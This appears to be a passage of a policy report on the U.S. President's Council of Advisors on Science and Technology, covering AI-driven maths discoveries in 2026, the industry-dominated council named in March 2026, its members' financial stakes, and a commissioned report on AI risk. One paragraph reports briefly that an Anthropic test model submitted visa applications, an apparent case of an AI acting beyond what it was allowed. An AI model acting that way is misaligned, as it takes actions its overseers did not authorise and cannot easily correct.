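The report described current AI as "still quite weak at demonstrating true creativity, analysis, or high-level strategic thinking". In its account, people would choose the direction of research and draw the deeper conclusions, while AI would search large datasets, suggest candidates and do routine work. This division of labour looked out of date in mathematics, Tao's field, little more than two years later.

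In July 2026, Tao discussed one of the new results in his paper *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. The conjecture is a long-standing claim in algebra, and the AI model Fable had helped find an example that disproved it in three or more dimensions. Tao noted that the example was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The discovery is therefore not easily explained by tireless searching, the strength the council had credited to AI.

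In other results, people did even less of the creative work. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that an internal model had found the core of a new algorithm with no human input. The algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that they credited the main ideas entirely to AI. They verified, simplified and clarified the work, nearly the reverse of the roles the council had expected.

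The council's advice on checking AI's results has held up much better. Tao told the April 2024 meeting that mathematicians should pair AI with formal verification, in which software checks every step of a proof. Several of the major AI proofs of 2026 came with versions written for Lean, a program that does this. Other sciences have no equivalent for most of their claims. A laboratory still has to make a proposed superconductor and measure it, so the results in mathematics do not show that AI could work without people in Greene's field.

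The report also included a prediction and a value judgement, that research "will (and should) continue to be directed by human scientists". Better AI can prove the prediction wrong without settling whether human scientists should direct research. Tao's tone was already less comfortable in March 2026, before the results described here. In an essay with Tanya Klowden, whom the council had thanked for helping with its report, he still defined AI as a broad range of computer tools. But Klowden and Tao (2026) also wrote that AI had quickly gone from a novelty to a vital resource and, in some cases, to "a present existential threat".

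## The second Trump administration's council, since 2025: industry leaders and a report on AI risk

Trump signed Executive Order 14177 on 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office. The order lists AI, quantum computing and advanced biotechnology as technologies that could "reshape the global balance of power". Its goal is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", a stronger version of the aim in his 2019 order. Trump also complained in the order that "ideological dogmas" in science had put group identity above individual achievement.

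*President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership*, a White House fact sheet issued with the order, said the council would champion "bold investments in innovation" and the removal of bureaucratic barriers. Neither document mentions risks from AI, which became the subject of the council's first known assignment.

The council then had no outside members for 14 months, compared with eight months under Biden. In a letter of 19 February 2026 from Representative Foushee's office (2026), members of Congress complained that they could find no recent public record of the council's membership or progress, and asked the co-chairs for a formal report on its plans. The newest material about the council on OSTP's website was from 2021, and the administration's list of its science achievements in 2025 did not mention PCAST.

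### The members announced in March 2026

Trump named 13 people on 25 March 2026, and the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) described them as the council's first members. Taylor gives their posts at the time:

| Member | Post |
|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | General partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz |
| Sergey Brin | Former president of Alphabet, Google's parent company |
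| Safra Catz | Vice chair and former chief executive of Oracle, a software and cloud computing company |
| Michael Dell | Chief executive of the computer maker Dell Technologies |
| Jacob DeWitte | Chief executive of Oklo, a nuclear power company |
| Fred Ehrsam | Co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and chief executive of a neurotechnology start-up |
| Larry Ellison | Executive chairman of Oracle |
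| David Friedberg | Former chief executive of The Climate Corporation, an agricultural technology company |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia |
| John Martinis | Physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara |
| Bob Mumgaard | Chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a fusion energy start-up |
| Lisa Su | Chief executive of the chipmaker AMD |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook |

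Su had served on Biden's council and Dell on George W. Bush's. Goldman (2026) pointed out in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* that Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI were not on the list.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser and the director of OSTP, said the council would focus on "the opportunities and challenges that emerging technologies present to the American worker". None of the 13 comes from a trade union or studies labour markets. Kratsios's co-chair, the venture capitalist David Sacks, emphasised making sure that America "leads—and wins" in AI.

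The White House promised more members "in the near future", but the membership appears not to have changed by early December 2026. Trump could name another nine, because the limit of 24 includes the two co-chairs. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, told Scientific American that the number was 11, which would be correct only if the co-chairs didn't count toward the limit.

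Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, and the company reinstated him less than two weeks later, on 23 November, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (November 2026). The White House's top economic adviser defended Trump's intervention in the affair (Viviani, 2026, *White House defends Trump’s Nvidia intervention as Jensen Huang faces Capitol Hill*). The White House does not seem to have announced any change to Huang's seat on the council. Resigning from Nvidia would not have ended his membership automatically, because Order 14177 does not require members to hold a company post.

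### David Sacks's position as co-chair

Order 14177 reserves both co-chair positions for White House officials, and Sacks qualified because he was Special Advisor for AI & Crypto. Biden's rules let two members from outside government serve as co-chairs alongside the science adviser, according to FedScoop.

Sacks gave up his post as AI and crypto czar on 26 March 2026, a day after the White House had confirmed him as co-chair of PCAST. Reuters reported that his time as a special government employee had ended, and he told Bloomberg Television that he had "used up" his days, as quoted by DL News. An administration official confirmed his departure to the Daily Signal. In its article *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, Mitchell (2026) noted that he had not served the days consecutively. Senator Warren's office (2025) had explained in a letter the previous September that a day counts towards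 the 130-day limit if the employee does more than trivial work, even without pay.

Sacks stayed on as co-chair, and news reports still described him that way in November. The legal basis is unclear. The Federal Register's editorial notes on Order 14177 list its extension in September 2025 but no amendment that would let an outsider co-chair the council. The most likely explanation is that Trump chose to keep him. The president wrote the rule on co-chairs himself, and nobody else could enforce it in court.

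The co-chairs can put questions to the council, require agencies to give it information as far as the law permits, and request security clearances so that members can advise on classified matters. Trump's order gave these powers to two officials, but a private investor now appears to hold them jointly with Kratsios.

### The dispute over who should sit on the council

Twelve of the 13 members come from companies, compared with just under half on Trump's first council and about a quarter on Biden's.

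Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, objected that the council had only one university researcher and no biologist, which he said left the country "unbelievably ill prepared for an age of biotechnology". SEJ's *Trump's New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires*, an excerpt from a Science magazine article, reported that the list of members included few women and several of Trump's biggest political supporters from the technology industry.

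The administration presents the members as chosen on merit. In its fact sheet, it promised to bring together "the brightest minds from academia, industry, and government" and to "prioritize measurable results". Kratsios said the council "unites America's brightest minds" to advise on the most pressing national issues. These are reasons to appoint accomplished people, but not to draw nearly all of them from business. Evans found the list unsurprising because PCAST's membership has historically reflected the president's priorities, and Trump's include AI, quantum technology and nuclear fusion.

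Some of the criticism was exaggerated. One news article was headlined *Trump staffs science and technology panel with non-scientists*, but Martinis shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics, and three of the chief executives have doctorates from MIT: Su in electrical engineering, DeWitte in nuclear engineering and Mumgaard in applied plasma physics. Laura Greene, who co-led the AI working group on Biden's council, called Martinis and Su "outstanding, both in science and technology".

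The stronger objection is that the council has almost nobody whose job is to test the claims of chip, cloud and AI companies independently. Martinis is the only academic, and his field is quantum physics. The people who run those companies do know things about the technology that few academics can, including what it costs and how customers use it.

All 13 members have a financial interest in the growth of AI, according to R&D World's *A financial stake in AI* (2026). Five of them (Brin, Zuckerberg, Ellison, Dell and Huang) were worth a combined $874 billion at the end of March 2026. Dell Technologies had more than $43 billion in unfilled orders for AI servers. According to R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake*, Oracle, the only company with two seats, had a partnership with OpenAI worth more than $300 billion over five years.

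The members' interests sometimes differ. Limits on chip exports would reduce sales at Nvidia and AMD, while compulsory testing of AI models would mainly burden developers such as Google and Meta. Nearly all the members would gain from faster construction of data centres, including the two energy executives if the centres bought power from their companies. The council may therefore be better at exposing one company's self-interested arguments than at questioning an assumption the whole industry shares.

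### Conflict-of-interest waivers

The published waivers concern Sacks and date from his time as special adviser. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he had sold some holdings, including stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, cites a New York Times analysis that found 708 technology investments in his financial disclosure.

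Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers". She said they lacked a rigorous and objective analysis, and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". It is unclear whether the documents cover his work as co-chair.

No waivers for the other members appear to be public. Members may not have needed waivers before they began work on a particular matter, so this does not prove that anyone has broken the rules.

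### Advice outside the council

Members can also influence AI policy without the council. Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI safety on 21 May 2026, and the White House had invited the heads of the largest technology companies to the ceremony. He called off the signing hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Sacks and Musk had all spoken to him between the previous evening and that morning.

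The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, citing multiple reports, says the calls "tipped the scales". A source told Axios that Trump dropped the order mainly because he "just hates regulation", so he might have done so without the calls. Trump said he did not want to endanger the country's lead over China.

Only two of the three callers sat on PCAST, which suggests that access to Trump mattered more than membership. The conversations were not council meetings, so the rules on public notice, minutes and open attendance did not apply. A formal council report at least has to be made public, so other experts can check its evidence.

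### The commissioned report on AI risk

On 15 October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, gave the council its first known AI assignment. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. The task force is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is also following up on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that AI executives signed in September.

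At its first official meeting, the task force adopted a charter and agreed to commission a PCAST report on AI risk, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The report is to cover three areas:

1. Cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power and communications networks.
2. Biosecurity and "dual-use applications", meaning tools that can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes.
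3. "Model control and accountability".

The third area is the least clearly defined. It could include keeping an AI system within its instructions, controlling who can use or copy it, and deciding who is responsible for any harm. The task force had just dealt with an example in its first case, which concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force's leaders responded by warning companies not to delay reporting such incidents.

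The brief is a considerable change for PCAST, since neither of the two previous councils examined the loss of human control over advanced AI. The current council was chosen to help America win in AI, but its brief on AI's dangers is wider than either of theirs. The brief does not commit the administration to act on the council's findings. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reported that the task force's meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

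The council has no biologist, which could make biosecurity particularly difficult for it. It could bring in specialists through technical advisory groups, which Order 14177 allows it to set up. The order requires the council to consult its co-chairs when it creates such groups, so the co-chairs would have considerable influence over the evidence.

### Members' companies within the report's scope

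Google and Meta are the most directly affected because they develop advanced AI models, and all three areas concern what such models can do. Both were due to discuss voluntary safety testing with Trump's advisers in August 2026, according to Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026). Zuckerberg runs Meta. Brin no longer heads Alphabet, but he came out of retirement in 2023 to lead Google's response on AI, and he still has a fortune of about $220 billion.

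Nvidia, AMD, Dell and Oracle supply the chips, servers and cloud computing that AI models run on. The report would cover their businesses if the council considered how to secure data centres, or whether suppliers should monitor what customers do with large amounts of computing power. Oracle also has an indirect interest in any rules for OpenAI, its partner. Recommendations on protecting the power supply could apply to Oklo and Commonwealth Fusion. Andreessen and Sacks have interests as technology investors.

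OpenAI and Anthropic have no one on the council, although the report would cover their models too. Members from Google and Meta could help write advice that applies to their competitors. They could weaken safety recommendations, which is the usual worry about executives, but they could also favour requirements that their own companies already meet and rivals would find expensive.

If the members are special government employees, federal conflict-of-interest law would probably require large shareholders such as Zuckerberg and Brin to get waivers before working on a recommendation aimed at AI developers as a class.

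### The cancelled meeting of November 2026

The council was due to hold its first meeting on Friday 6 November 2026, more than 21 months after Trump created it. AIP's *Science Policy This Week* (2026) listed the meeting among the week's main events. According to the official announcement, the council would advise the new task force.

The administration cancelled the council's meeting. An Energy Department spokesperson confirmed the decision, according to *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs* (Sunil, 2026). The department's website briefly showed 13 November as the new date, but the department withdrew that date by email.

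The White House did not respond to questions about the reason for the cancellation, according to Ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site that summarised Reuters' reporting. Technology shares had fallen sharply the day before, which Sunil linked to investors' fears that Democratic gains in the midterm elections would slow AI down. In *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*, Rowe (2026) reported the cancellation in the context of the Democrats' election victories. Neither article shows that the elections or the markets caused the cancellation.

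By early December there was no public sign of a rescheduled meeting, a working group or a draft. A working group could have started in private, but the full council would normally still vote on the report in public.

The task force has 120 days, which end on 12 February 2027 if counted from 15 October. It does not seem to have announced a separate deadline for PCAST. To meet the February date, the council would have to work faster than its predecessors. Biden's council took almost six months to answer his question about AI in research, and Trump's first council took more than seven months from its first meeting to make its AI recommendations.

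A delay would also change the report's audience. According to Sunil, Democrats take control of Congress in January and plan bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI systems and clarify when AI companies are liable for harm. Both proposals overlap with "model control and accountability". The council's term runs until 30 September 2027, so it could still publish after the task force's deadline, but Congress may already be debating these bills by then.
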